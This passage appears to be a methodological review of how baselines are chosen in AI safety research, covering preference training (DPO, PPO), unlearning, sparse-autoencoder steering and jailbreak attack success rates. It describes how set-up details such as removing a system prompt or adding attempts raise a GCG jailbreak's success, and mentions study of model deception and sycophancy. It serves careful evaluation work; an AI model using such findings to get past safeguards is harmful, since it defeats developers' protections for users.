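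Models may also have less room to improve than their scores imply. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate from a small test with people that about a tenth of the attacked images no longer match their original labels. An image labeled "horse" may no longer look like a horse, for example, so a model can be marked wrong for giving the same answer a person would. They estimate that people score around 90%, close to the limit they predict for networks with unlimited computing power.

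Bunzel used the leaderboard to measure how much ordinary accuracy the robust models lose. He compared each one with a published score for the same or a similar architecture without adversarial training, and found an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. He says this comparison isolates the effect of adversarial training, but the recipes can differ in other ways too. For the ImageNet networks in PyTorch's collection, he deliberately used scores from the original recipes instead of the improved ones. Measured against PyTorch's improved score, a robust ResNet-50 would appear to lose almost five points more.

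## Comparisons of preference training and safety fine-tuning

Developers mostly make language models safer by training them on examples of good answers or on people's choices between two answers. Direct evidence that a better recipe can erase a safety advantage is scarcer for these methods than for adversarial training. In a 2024 study, a 44-point safety gap between two leading methods shrank to under four points after the researchers gave the weaker method a new starting model and cleaner data. Most of the other evidence comes from mathematics tests, or shows only that recipes differ enough to make a reported safety gain doubtful.

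### How preference training works

A pretrained language model continues text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it further on prompts paired with good answers, which it learns to imitate.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds comparisons. For a prompt x, a person or another model picks the better of two answers, giving a winner y_w and a loser y_l. A separate network, the reward model, learns from these choices to score answers. The language model then writes answers of its own, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts its weights to raise the average of

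r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability from a reference model, usually the SFT model. The second term penalizes moving away from the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves, by minimizing

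L = −log σ(β [log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))])

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If the model doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the loss with β = 0.1 falls to 0.63. DPO takes less compute than PPO because the model doesn't generate answers during training, but it learns only from answers already in the dataset.

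### What the recipe includes

The recipe includes the starting model, the preference data, the learning rate, β, the maximum response length, and the prompt template (the fixed text around a user's request). For PPO, it also includes the reward model. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) lists the settings for five methods in a single comparison.

| Method | Learning rate | Examples per update, per processor | Length limit in tokens |
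|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.0000005 | 32 | 512 |
| KTO (learns from single answers marked good or bad) | 0.0000005 | 32 | 512 |
| SimPO (DPO without a reference model) | 0.0000005 | 32 | 1,024 |
| ORPO (combines SFT and preferences) | 0.000005 | 32 | 512 |
| PPO | 0.000003 | 8 | 256 for the prompt, 256 for the answer |

The learning rates differ by a factor of ten. Each may suit its method, but the list doesn't show whether the search for a good rate was equally thorough for all five methods.

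One badly chosen setting can make a method look useless. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) introduces two variants of DPO that also use ratings of the answers. For one variant, changing one setting moved the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, from 2.4% to 23.5%, compared with 15.1% for the SFT model. The researchers chose the setting using this same win rate, and the best values differed for another family of models.

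### DPO and PPO on safety data

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset of answer pairs labelled for both helpfulness and safety. The safety rate is the share of answers that the dataset's official evaluation model classifies as safe. They measured helpfulness relative to Beaver, a released model.

| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
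|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| PPO from that model | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Pairs of two unsafe answers also removed | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| Pairs of two safe answers also removed | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of DPO on newly written answers | 99.9% | −2.96 |

The further SFT added 16 points to DPO's safety rate but only 0.1 to PPO's, so the benefit of a better starting model depends heavily on the algorithm. After the data cleaning, DPO trailed PPO by 3.7 points instead of 44.1. PPO was not trained on the cleaned data, but its safety rate was already 99.5%, so it could have gained at most 0.5 points.

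DPO became very safe only in versions that were much less helpful than the PPO model, which still supports Xu and colleagues' preference for PPO. The four-round version of DPO is also hard to classify because it trains on the model's own new answers and labels them with a reward model, which are two of the main features of PPO.

Xu and colleagues explain DPO's sensitivity with an example of three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of one half each and never produces the third. The only preference pair in the data ranks the first answer above the second. DPO can reach its lowest loss by giving the second answer zero probability, regardless of the third answer's probability, so the trained model could produce the third answer 90% of the time. PPO avoids this because its penalty for producing an answer the reference model never gives is infinite. Real models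 give almost every answer some probability, so the problem is less extreme in practice, but the example shows why DPO might benefit from a starting model that already writes answers like those in the data.

PPO also needed tuning to perform well. On introductory programming problems, Xu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if one of five attempts passed the tests. An SFT model solved 38.6%, repeated DPO 34.2%, and PPO with a basic setup 18.0%. Rescaling PPO's learning signal within each batch raised its score to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model toward the trained one raised it to 44.4%. DPO therefore leads by 16 points or trails by 10, depending on the version of PPO used. The tuning mattered much less for ordinary dialogue, where even basic PPO was ahead of DPO.

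### The effect of the preference data

In Xu and colleagues' study, the improved DPO and PPO runs used different data. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two algorithms using the same starting model, Tülu 2 13B, and the same preference data. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average across all tests and 2.3 points higher on the safety tests, which covered toxic text and the handling of unsafe requests.

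| Safety score by preference data | DPO | PPO | Lead of PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 92.0 | 92.6 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 67.3 | 79.4 | +12.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 93.4 | 92.8 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 93.3 | 92.6 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 91.9 | 91.8 | −0.1 |

PPO's average lead in safety comes almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena dataset, which consists of volunteers' votes on chatbot answers. Training on this dataset with either algorithm lowered the model's safety score from its initial 91.8. Without this dataset, DPO leads by 0.2 points. It would be fairer to say that PPO did less damage with one unsuitable dataset, rather than that PPO is safer.

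The choice of data affected safety scores far more than the choice of algorithm. When Ivison and colleagues trained with DPO on 14 datasets, the model trained on Chatbot Arena scored 58.1 for safety, and the others scored between 89.5 and 93.1. The starting model already scored 91.8, which left little room for improvement. This may be why the two algorithms look much closer here than in the study by Xu and colleagues, where the starting model was safe only 41.6% of the time.

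The reward model had a smaller effect. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised PPO's score on school mathematics from 53.0 to 58.0, but raised its average over all tests only from 62.2 to 62.8.

### Twenty versions of DPO

Researchers have published many variants of DPO, usually claiming an improvement. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 variants, using five seeds for each and the same data, optimizer and learning rate. No variant scored significantly higher than DPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after a Bonferroni correction for the 19 comparisons. Only SimPO differed significantly, scoring 11.5 points lower.

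Li's conclusion that changes to the loss are worth about one point is stronger than the data allow. ORPO averaged 53.9% against DPO's 49.8% (p = 0.013). A four-point improvement would be useful, but five seeds are too few to tell whether it is real when DPO's scores have a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

SimPO's poor result may partly come from the shared settings. SimPO divides an answer's log-probability by its length, but DPO does not (*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, 2025), so the same β gives SimPO a much weaker signal. Li lists a β of 0.1, while *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* uses 2.0 for SimPO.

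At 7 billion parameters, however, SimPO was the best of the five methods tested, with 85.8%. DPO scored 83.9% and SFT came last with 76.4%, although SFT had beaten both on the smaller model. Li attributes the reversal to model size, but two other causes could contribute:

- Scoring: Li counted only answers in the required format. A more lenient rule would lower SimPO's score by 4.9 points and raise SFT's by 3.9, leaving them almost level at about 80.9% and 80.3%.
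- Learning rate: Li used 0.000001 for every method, which may be too low for SFT. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, used a rate 20 times higher for SFT than for most of their DPO-style training.

Li also found that a software bug had made runs with different seeds identical. The reruns after the fix covered models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters but not 7 billion, so the variation between seeds is unknown for the largest models.

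None of these tests measured safety, and differences on one task may not carry over to another. Scores for five of the methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on MATH, a set of harder problems. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* did include safety, and no method was best on all five of its criteria.

Larger searches in other areas of reinforcement learning suggest that reliable rankings may need a lot of tuning. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that, for algorithms on control tasks, settings caused more variation than seeds in 92% of cases, or 83% without outliers. In tasks with continuous controls, the ranking of algorithms still depended on the tuning budget after the best scores began to level off. A search that finds good settings for each method can therefore still be too short to show which method is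 better.

### The base model as a confounder

A safety method can also look better because researchers applied it to a more capable model. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that, across dozens of models, scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with both general capability and training compute. The title refers to presenting an improvement in capability as progress in safety. The paper proposes that safety research should pursue goals that can be empirically separated from general improvements in capability.

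Hu and colleagues show how much the base model can matter. They applied the same SFT recipe, with 4,000 safety examples and 16,000 general ones, to four base models. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, averaged here over plain requests and 20 ways of disguising them. MMLU measures general knowledge.

| Base model | MMLU after safety SFT | Attack success after safety SFT | Attack success with their full method |
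|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 43.8% | 26.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.0% | 11.3% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.5% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3% | 30.2% | 0.9% |

A paper that trained Llama-3.1-8B and copied its baseline from Llama-2-7B could report a 17-point improvement without any new method. Capability can't fully explain this gap, because Mistral-7B has a higher MMLU score than Llama-2-7B but a worse attack success rate. Using the same base model for every method is therefore safer than adjusting the scores for capability.

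A model can seem safe because it lacks ability. Before any safety training, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 78.2% of plain requests but only 0.7% of requests in ciphers and other encodings, probably because it couldn't read them. A more capable model could do worse on the encoded requests just because it understands them.

The opposite mistake also happens. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins et al., 2026), some models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the automated judge marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe.

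### Defences for fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning on even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so researchers have developed ways to preserve safety during fine-tuning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe how two widely cited defences, SaLoRA and SafeLoRA, were tested under different conditions. Both build on LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The original experiments differ in which layers were trained, the size of the matrices, the learning rate, the number of epochs, the harmful test questions and the judge that scored the answers. Nobody can rank the two methods from the published scores, though this doesn't mean either one fails.

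How harmful an undefended baseline looks can depend on how long it was trained. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five datasets with four LoRA setups. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two epochs and then less common, while accuracy on the fine-tuning task kept rising. Most users would pick the last epoch for its accuracy. A researcher who stopped the baseline after one epoch could therefore credit a defence with fixing damage that longer training would have partly undone. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing training settings by performance on the fine-tuning task.

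The choice of learning rate may distort comparisons in a similar way. *AsFT* (2025) reports that two rival defences, SafeInstr and BEA, work well only within a narrow range of learning rates, while its own method, AsFT, works across a wider one. If all three were compared at a single rate outside the narrow range, AsFT could win by a large margin even if the methods performed equally well at their best learning rates.

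*Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) addresses a mismatch of this kind. Its main results compare a new method trained with LoRA to a baseline, constrained SFT, trained with full fine-tuning. The researchers also trained each method with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, which gives the four scores needed to separate the effect of the method from that of the fine-tuning type.

### The baselines in one safety paper

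*Alignment-Weighted DPO* is detailed enough to show how one paper can mix several kinds of baseline. Hu and colleagues first train a model to reason about whether a request is harmful before answering. They then apply a form of DPO that puts more weight on whichever needs more correction, the reasoning or the final answer. The baselines described in their appendix fall into these groups.

| Kind of baseline | Comparisons in the paper |
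|---|---|
| Copied | None identified |
| Re-scored | Released chat models, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and released reasoning models |
| Retrained on the same data | Standard DPO, on Llama-3.1-8B |
| Retrained on different data | Safety SFT followed by DPO, and SFT without safety examples |
| Tuned | None reported |
| Re-scored or retrained, not stated | SafeChain, Representation Rerouting, STAIR |

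The new method's lead over DPO depends on which DPO baseline is used. On Llama-3.1-8B, the new method has an attack success rate of 0.81%. Safety SFT followed by DPO has a rate of 1.00%, but it starts from a model without the reasoning training and learns from older preference data. Standard DPO retrained on the new data has a rate of 1.83%, which gives the new method a larger lead.

About four fifths of that one-point lead comes from the four encoding attacks, where standard DPO averages 4.32% and the new method 0.11%. For standard DPO, the standard deviation across the four is 6.5 points, which suggests that one encoding caused most of its failures. On the other tests, the lead averages about 0.3 points.

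Hu and colleagues tried five learning rates for their own method on Llama-3.2-3B but report no such search for DPO. The best learning rate gave an attack success rate of 0.58%. The one they used for the other models gave 1.85%, which is worse than the 1.04% for safety SFT followed by DPO. They say standard DPO is also highly sensitive to the learning rate, so the same search might have improved the baseline. This is a reason to doubt the size of their method's lead over DPO, but not its much larger improvement over safety SFT alone, most of which standard DPO also achieves.

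The starting model matters in the comparison with STAIR, which builds on a chat model that already has safety training. Hu and colleagues report that their method beats the strongest version of STAIR when they start from the base model (0.81% against 1.33%) but loses when they start from the chat model (2.92% against 1.33%). They point out that this version of STAIR needs three rounds of training, while their method needs one.

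Hu and colleagues also report that DPO reduced Mistral's MMLU score from 48.32% to 41.45%. Their table gives the same average and spread for DPO on Llama-2-7B, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

### Automated researchers and human ideas

An unequal number of attempts can also distort comparisons of the people or AI systems that invent safety methods. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tests AI systems that propose training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The best automated methods outperformed the researchers' methods.

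The human methods were "one-shot", while the automated side is represented by its strongest results. Selecting the best results favours whichever side makes more attempts, partly because some methods do well on the selection benchmarks by luck. The best automated methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in audits with longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. But these tests don't show whether people with the same number of attempts would have found equally good methods.

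Another experiment in the study comes closer to comparing the ideas themselves. Starting the automated researchers from human ideas did not improve their results. If both versions had the same budget, this suggests that the source of the first idea mattered little once the search began. The human researchers' lower scores may then reflect their limited chance to test and revise more than the quality of their ideas.

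## Unlearning and steering methods against simple baselines

Preference training changes how a model answers in general, but some safety methods have a narrower aim. Unlearning trains a model to lose chosen knowledge, such as how to make a weapon or the details of a private person's life. Steering alters a model's behaviour while it writes by changing its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Developers can sometimes get a similar effect by adding a sentence to the prompt, so a comparison that omits this option can make a complicated method look more useful than it is.

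### A missing baseline and an outdated one

Retraining a baseline with an up-to-date recipe corrects a score that was too low, but it doesn't help when a comparison leaves out a simple baseline altogether. Suppose a new steering method scores 0.6 and an older one 0.4, with both tuned equally well. The gain of 0.2 is real, but if a one-line prompt scores 0.9, someone who only wants to change the model's behaviour has little reason to use either method.

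When researchers add a missing baseline, they still need good settings for both methods. The wording of a prompt is a setting, so a carelessly worded prompt is an undertuned baseline. A simple baseline can also win because the more complicated method was poorly tuned, which critics say happened in AxBench, a large comparison of steering methods.

### Prompts and filters in place of unlearning

*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts and filters, which don't change the model's weights, on three unlearning benchmarks.

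The first benchmark measures how much a model still knows about the Harry Potter books. A prompt telling Llama-2-7B to answer as if it had never heard of them halved its familiarity score, but 20 steps of fine-tuning worked better. The prompt also reduced accuracy on HellaSwag, a common-sense test with four options per question, from 57.7% to 18.9%, which is worse than guessing.

The second benchmark, TOFU, consists of questions about invented authors, some of whom the model has to forget. The prompt had no effect, but a program that searched for the forgotten authors' names blocked 92% to 100% of the questions about them and left the other answers intact. It works because nearly every question names exactly one author, so its success is more a sign of a weakness in the benchmark than a way to protect privacy.

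The third, WMDP, has multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or launch a cyberattack. The filter was a second language model that judged whether each question would suit an ordinary college exam. If it judged that a question would not, the main model was told to give a random incorrect answer. SSD and RMU are unlearning methods that change the model's weights, and their scores come from the paper that introduced the benchmark.

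| Accuracy (%) | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP chemistry | College virology | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 52.4 | 58.1 |
| SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 33.8 | 38.0 | 40.7 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 25.9 | 57.1 |
| Prompt | 48.7 | 39.8 | 39.0 | 41.6 | 46.1 |
| Filter | 47.5 | 37.4 | 35.3 | 48.2 | 56.6 |

Successful unlearning lowers the scores in the first three columns and leaves those in the last two unchanged. The filter roughly matches SSD on the dangerous questions and preserves much more general knowledge. RMU is harder to beat. In biology, it removed 84% of the model's advantage over the 25% expected from guessing, while the filter removed 42%. But RMU also reduced the college virology score almost to the level of guessing, while the filter lowered it by only four points. Thaker and colleagues conclude that guardrails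 can give results comparable to fine-tuning, which fits the comparison with SSD better than the one with RMU.

### Knowledge left in the weights

Defenders of unlearning object that a guardrail hides knowledge without removing it. Thaker and colleagues assume that users can reach the model only through its developer's service and won't try to trick it. A filter may be enough in that case, but it offers no protection once the developer releases the weights, because anyone can then run the model without the filter. The instruction to answer incorrectly may even rely on the knowledge, since a model must be able to identify the right answer to avoid it every time.

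Changing the weights doesn't guarantee removal either. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, a framework that puts nine unlearning methods and 16 measures into one codebase, tested this by relearning. They took models that had apparently forgotten a tenth of TOFU's authors and trained them on the forgotten material once more. For comparison, they did the same to a "retain model", which had never seen that material. They then calculated

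r = rise in the retain model's score / rise in the unlearned model's score

and capped r at 1. A lower value means that the unlearned model recovered the answers faster than a model learning them for the first time, which suggests that some of the knowledge was still there. The result was 0.48 when they scored answers by their word overlap with the reference, and 0.68 with extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer a model needs to see before it can complete the rest.

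The objection to guardrails is therefore fair, but it also applies to many unlearned models. A comparison of methods for making released weights safe needs a relearning test, which a filter fails automatically, but a filter is a valid baseline when the goal is to stop a hosted chatbot from answering. Dorna and colleagues exclude prompting methods on the separate ground that they become impractical as deletion requests accumulate. Other papers do include simple baselines, such as *GUARD* (2025), which compares its method of restricting a model's output during generation with both prompting and output filtering.

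### How the ranking of unlearning methods changes

Dorna and colleagues also compared eight methods on TOFU, using the same 1-billion-parameter model. They allotted 27 tuning trials to each method, though the ranges they list contain between 20 and 27 combinations. One of the simplest methods, GradDiff, minimizes

L = −γ × (loss on the material to forget) + α × (loss on the material to keep)

so it deliberately makes the model worse at the first and keeps it good at the second. The settings γ and α control the balance.

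Each model received scores for forgetting, usefulness and privacy. The privacy score measures how closely the model resembles the retain model in tests that try to detect whether a text was in the training data. The table gives the harmonic mean of all three scores, then of forgetting and usefulness only. A harmonic mean is low if any score in it is low.

| Method | With privacy | Rank | Without privacy | Rank |
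|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.53 | 1 | 0.49 | 6 |
| RMU | 0.52 | 2 | 0.53 | 5 |
| UNDIAL | 0.42 | 3 | 0.40 | 7 |
| AltPO | 0.15 | 4–6 | 0.76 | 2 |
| IdkNLL | 0.15 | 4–6 | 0.14 | 8 |
| NPO | 0.15 | 4–6 | 0.69 | 4 |
| IdkDPO | 0.14 | 7 | 0.71 | 3 |
| GradDiff | 0.009 | 8 | 0.87 | 1 |

GradDiff moves from last to first in the ranking without any change to the models. It scores 0.97 for forgetting but only 0.003 for privacy, because it damages the model's answers about the forgotten authors so badly that the damage reveals what was in the training data.

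The ranking that includes privacy seems more sensible. The retain model, which has nothing to forget, scores only 0.31 for forgetting, so a higher forgetting score does not mean cleaner removal. The two-part formula would give this ideal model about 0.47, lower than six of the eight methods.

However, the team chose each method's settings by the two-part score, because the privacy tests need a retain model that a developer wouldn't normally have. The search therefore favoured settings that forget aggressively, which the final ranking then penalised. GradDiff might have done better with gentler settings. Equal tuning budgets don't make a comparison fair if the tuning target suits some methods better than others.

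More recent work also finds that results depend heavily on settings. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) re-evaluates unlearning in models that handle both images and text. It finds that most benchmarks train every method with the same configuration, although the ranges of settings that work well are very different for different methods. Without separate tuning, the model in many runs lost the material it was meant to keep as readily as the material it was meant to forget. After each method was tuned separately, the best ones were much more selective. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) adds that the best settings don't carry over to other datasets or models.

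Researchers still differ in how much they tune each method. *BLADE* (2026) leaves most of its baselines at OpenUnlearning's default settings but adjusts two settings of its own method for each benchmark. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) tries 150 configurations across ten methods, but the number per method ranges from three for plain gradient ascent to 27 for NPO and RMU. Some of that difference is natural because gradient ascent has little to tune except its learning rate. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) avoids the imbalance on one task by giving every method nine runs, using nine learning rates for gradient ascent. It also reports the best trade-offs each method reached, so the ranking doesn't depend on a rule for picking one run.

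The clearest reversal of a ranking so far is still the one in *OpenUnlearning*, and it came from the scoring rule, not from tuning.

### Steering with a sparse autoencoder

To steer a model, researchers usually add a multiple of some direction d to its activations x at one layer:

x → x + αd

Steering has no effect if the strength α is too low, and the model produces gibberish if it is too high. A simple way to find the direction d, called difference-in-means, is to average the activations on texts that contain a concept, such as baseball, and subtract the average on texts that don't.

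A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without labelled texts. It is a small network that converts x into a much longer list of numbers z, then tries to rebuild x from it:

z = σ(xW₁ + b₁)

x̂ = zW₂ + b₂

The function σ sets small values to zero. Training minimizes the rebuilding error plus a penalty for each number in z that isn't zero:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of nonzero entries in z)

Only a few entries are therefore active at a time. Each entry is called a feature, and researchers hope that it stands for a single understandable concept. Another language model typically labels the feature based on the texts that activate it. The feature's row in W₂ then serves as the steering direction.

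### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other steering methods, fine-tuning and prompting. It used two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model and steered each at two layers, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the labels of existing SAE features. The supervised methods learned from up to 144 examples per concept, while the SAEs had been trained without labels. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept.

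Each steered model answered ten ordinary requests per concept. A judge model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the request and writing fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three. For each concept, the team used half of the requests to choose the best of 14 steering strengths and the other half to measure the score. The reported scores are averages over the two layers.

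| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (fine-tunes small matrices that edit activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | Not run |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (the team's own steering method) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting has a clear lead only on the larger model, which probably follows instructions better. On the smaller model, it ties with LoReFT. The SAE performs poorly on both models and does worse than difference-in-means, a simple method that subtracts one average from another.

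SAEs also did badly at detecting whether a text contains a concept. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they averaged 0.695, against 0.914 for a classifier that only counts words. Using the labelled examples to pick a better feature for each concept raised the SAE score to 0.917 but did not improve steering. A feature that detects a concept, such as baseball, may not make the model talk about it.

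Wu, Arora and colleagues tuned the methods separately and acknowledge that poor automatic labels explain at least part of the SAEs' weakness.

### Replies to AxBench

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that AxBench used the wrong features. They amplify each feature once on a neutral prompt and leave out those that don't make their associated words more likely. This filter appears to triple the SAE score on the larger Gemma model.

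| SAE steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Rerun without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Rerun with the strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

As the middle row shows, three quarters of the improvement at layer 31 appeared before any filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that different test requests or an unstable judge may be responsible. They copied the other methods' scores from AxBench, so rerunning those methods might have raised their scores too. The filtered average also omits concepts whose features failed the test, while the other methods' averages cover all the concepts. The filter probably helps, especially at layer 20, but the claim that SAEs are now competitive with supervised methods rests on an uneven comparison. Even the best SAE score is about half that of prompting.

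Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, looked for better labels instead. They matched SAE features to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts and chose a steering strength for each feature. On several forums, the SAEs came close to AxBench's score for LoRA. But the tags are simpler than AxBench's labels, and prompting also improved with them. LoRA might score higher on the new concepts too, but they did not retrain it.

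Other work supports the suspicion that AxBench underestimated SAEs. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that selecting features by the usual statistical scores often misses the best ones for steering. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, show that different features need different steering strengths. AxBench already chose the strength separately for each concept, so its choice of features is the more likely weakness.

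Better training can also improve steering. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on AxBench, trained steering methods on pairs of answers with and without the concept, much as in preference training. This narrowed the gap with prompting on Gemma models of up to 27 billion parameters. The team also began varying the steering strength during training, and did the same for the older training objective, so the comparison doesn't credit the new objective with gains from that change.

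### Is prompting a fair baseline?

Jørgensen and Hansen say that prompting can seem an unfair baseline for steering because developers train these models to follow instructions. That doesn't matter to someone who just wants a different answer, since the training is already done. It matters more to a researcher who wants to know whether an SAE feature represents a concept such as baseball. Steering can test that by changing the feature and observing the output, which a prompt can't do.

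Steering may also withstand hostile users better than prompting does. When Wu, Yu and colleagues tried to stop models from mentioning a concept, some attacks in the user's message defeated the prompt but not the steering. AxBench would not measure this advantage because its requests are cooperative.

These are reasons to add tests, but not to leave prompting out. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) lists seven baselines. The only prompt tells the model to be a helpful assistant and doesn't mention the behaviour the other methods try to produce. Some newer work does better. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) always includes AxBench's prompting baseline, and *RealControlBench* (2026) tests both the unmodified model and one with a written instruction to show the target behaviour.

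## Comparing attacks and defences in red teaming

Most tests of steering use cooperative requests. In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a model do something its developer has forbidden, such as writing a phishing email. Researchers call a successful attack of this kind a jailbreak. One jailbreak is enough to show that a weakness exists, but comparing attacks or defences takes a number, usually the attack success rate:

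ASR = (requests with at least one response judged harmful) / (requests tested)

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because the rate counts requests, not attacks. An attack can fail 99 times on a request, work on the hundredth attempt and still count as a full success.

### What plays the part of the recipe

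When a study tests an attack, the recipe is everything else that affects the attack's measured success rate, including the target model and its version, the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text), the number of attempts, the computing power, the set of requests and the judge. When a study tests a defence, the recipe also includes the attack.

Small details of the set-up can matter a lot. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG, an automated attack that many papers use as a baseline, against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same 100 requests each time. Each later row of the table changes one detail of the set-up in the first row.

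| Set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Reference | 77% |
| Chat template from a popular software library | 85% |
| Input filter from the official GCG code | 78% |
| Model weights stored less precisely | 71% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

With 100 requests, a success rate near 77% has a standard error of about four points, so sampling error could easily explain the gap between 77% and 78%, but not the drop to 47%. In a separate test on Llama 2, a formatting error in the attack code cut GCG's success rate from 91% to 63%. The error is hard to notice because it isn't visible in the text. A researcher who compared a new attack with this faulty version of GCG would overstate the new attack's advantage by 28 points.

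*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that changing the length of the target model's response could also change the attack success rate by up to 30% when the judge only searched for refusal phrases. Earlier papers did not use a standard length.

The requests are often few and sometimes badly chosen. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 58%. Beyer and colleagues cite evaluations with as few as 40 requests. In AdvBench, a popular set of 520 requests, 24 ask for the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities in another set against the developer's policy. One clearly broke it, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. If a model answers those two, the attack success rate rises even though the policy allows the answers.

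### Fifty attempts against one

If an attack has the same chance p of succeeding on every independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

Suppose one paper reports a 92% success rate for an attack with 50 attempts, and another reports 50% for an attack with a single attempt. The first attack looks almost twice as good, but if its attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, it is only about a tenth as likely as the second to succeed on any one attempt.

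The formula can't correct for this because requests differ in difficulty. An average success rate of 5% per attempt could also mean that one request in 20 always succeeds and the others never do, in which case fifty attempts would give 5%, not 92%. The true figure can lie anywhere between those two, depending on how the difficulty is spread, so researchers have to run the attempts to measure it.

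Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses from Llama 2 models to each of 100 unaltered requests. At most randomness settings, about 20% of single responses counted as harmful. But the share of requests with at least one harmful response in 49 rose with the randomness, because more requests went from having almost no chance of a harmful response to having a small one.

They also found unequal numbers of attempts in a published comparison, which reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack and 31% for GCG. The new attack had 392 responses per request to choose from, while GCG had one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. They liken this to judging a medical treatment by comparing two-year survival in one group with three-year survival in the other. A fairer test would have sampled one response to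 each of 392 of the 500 candidate prompts that GCG produced while it ran.

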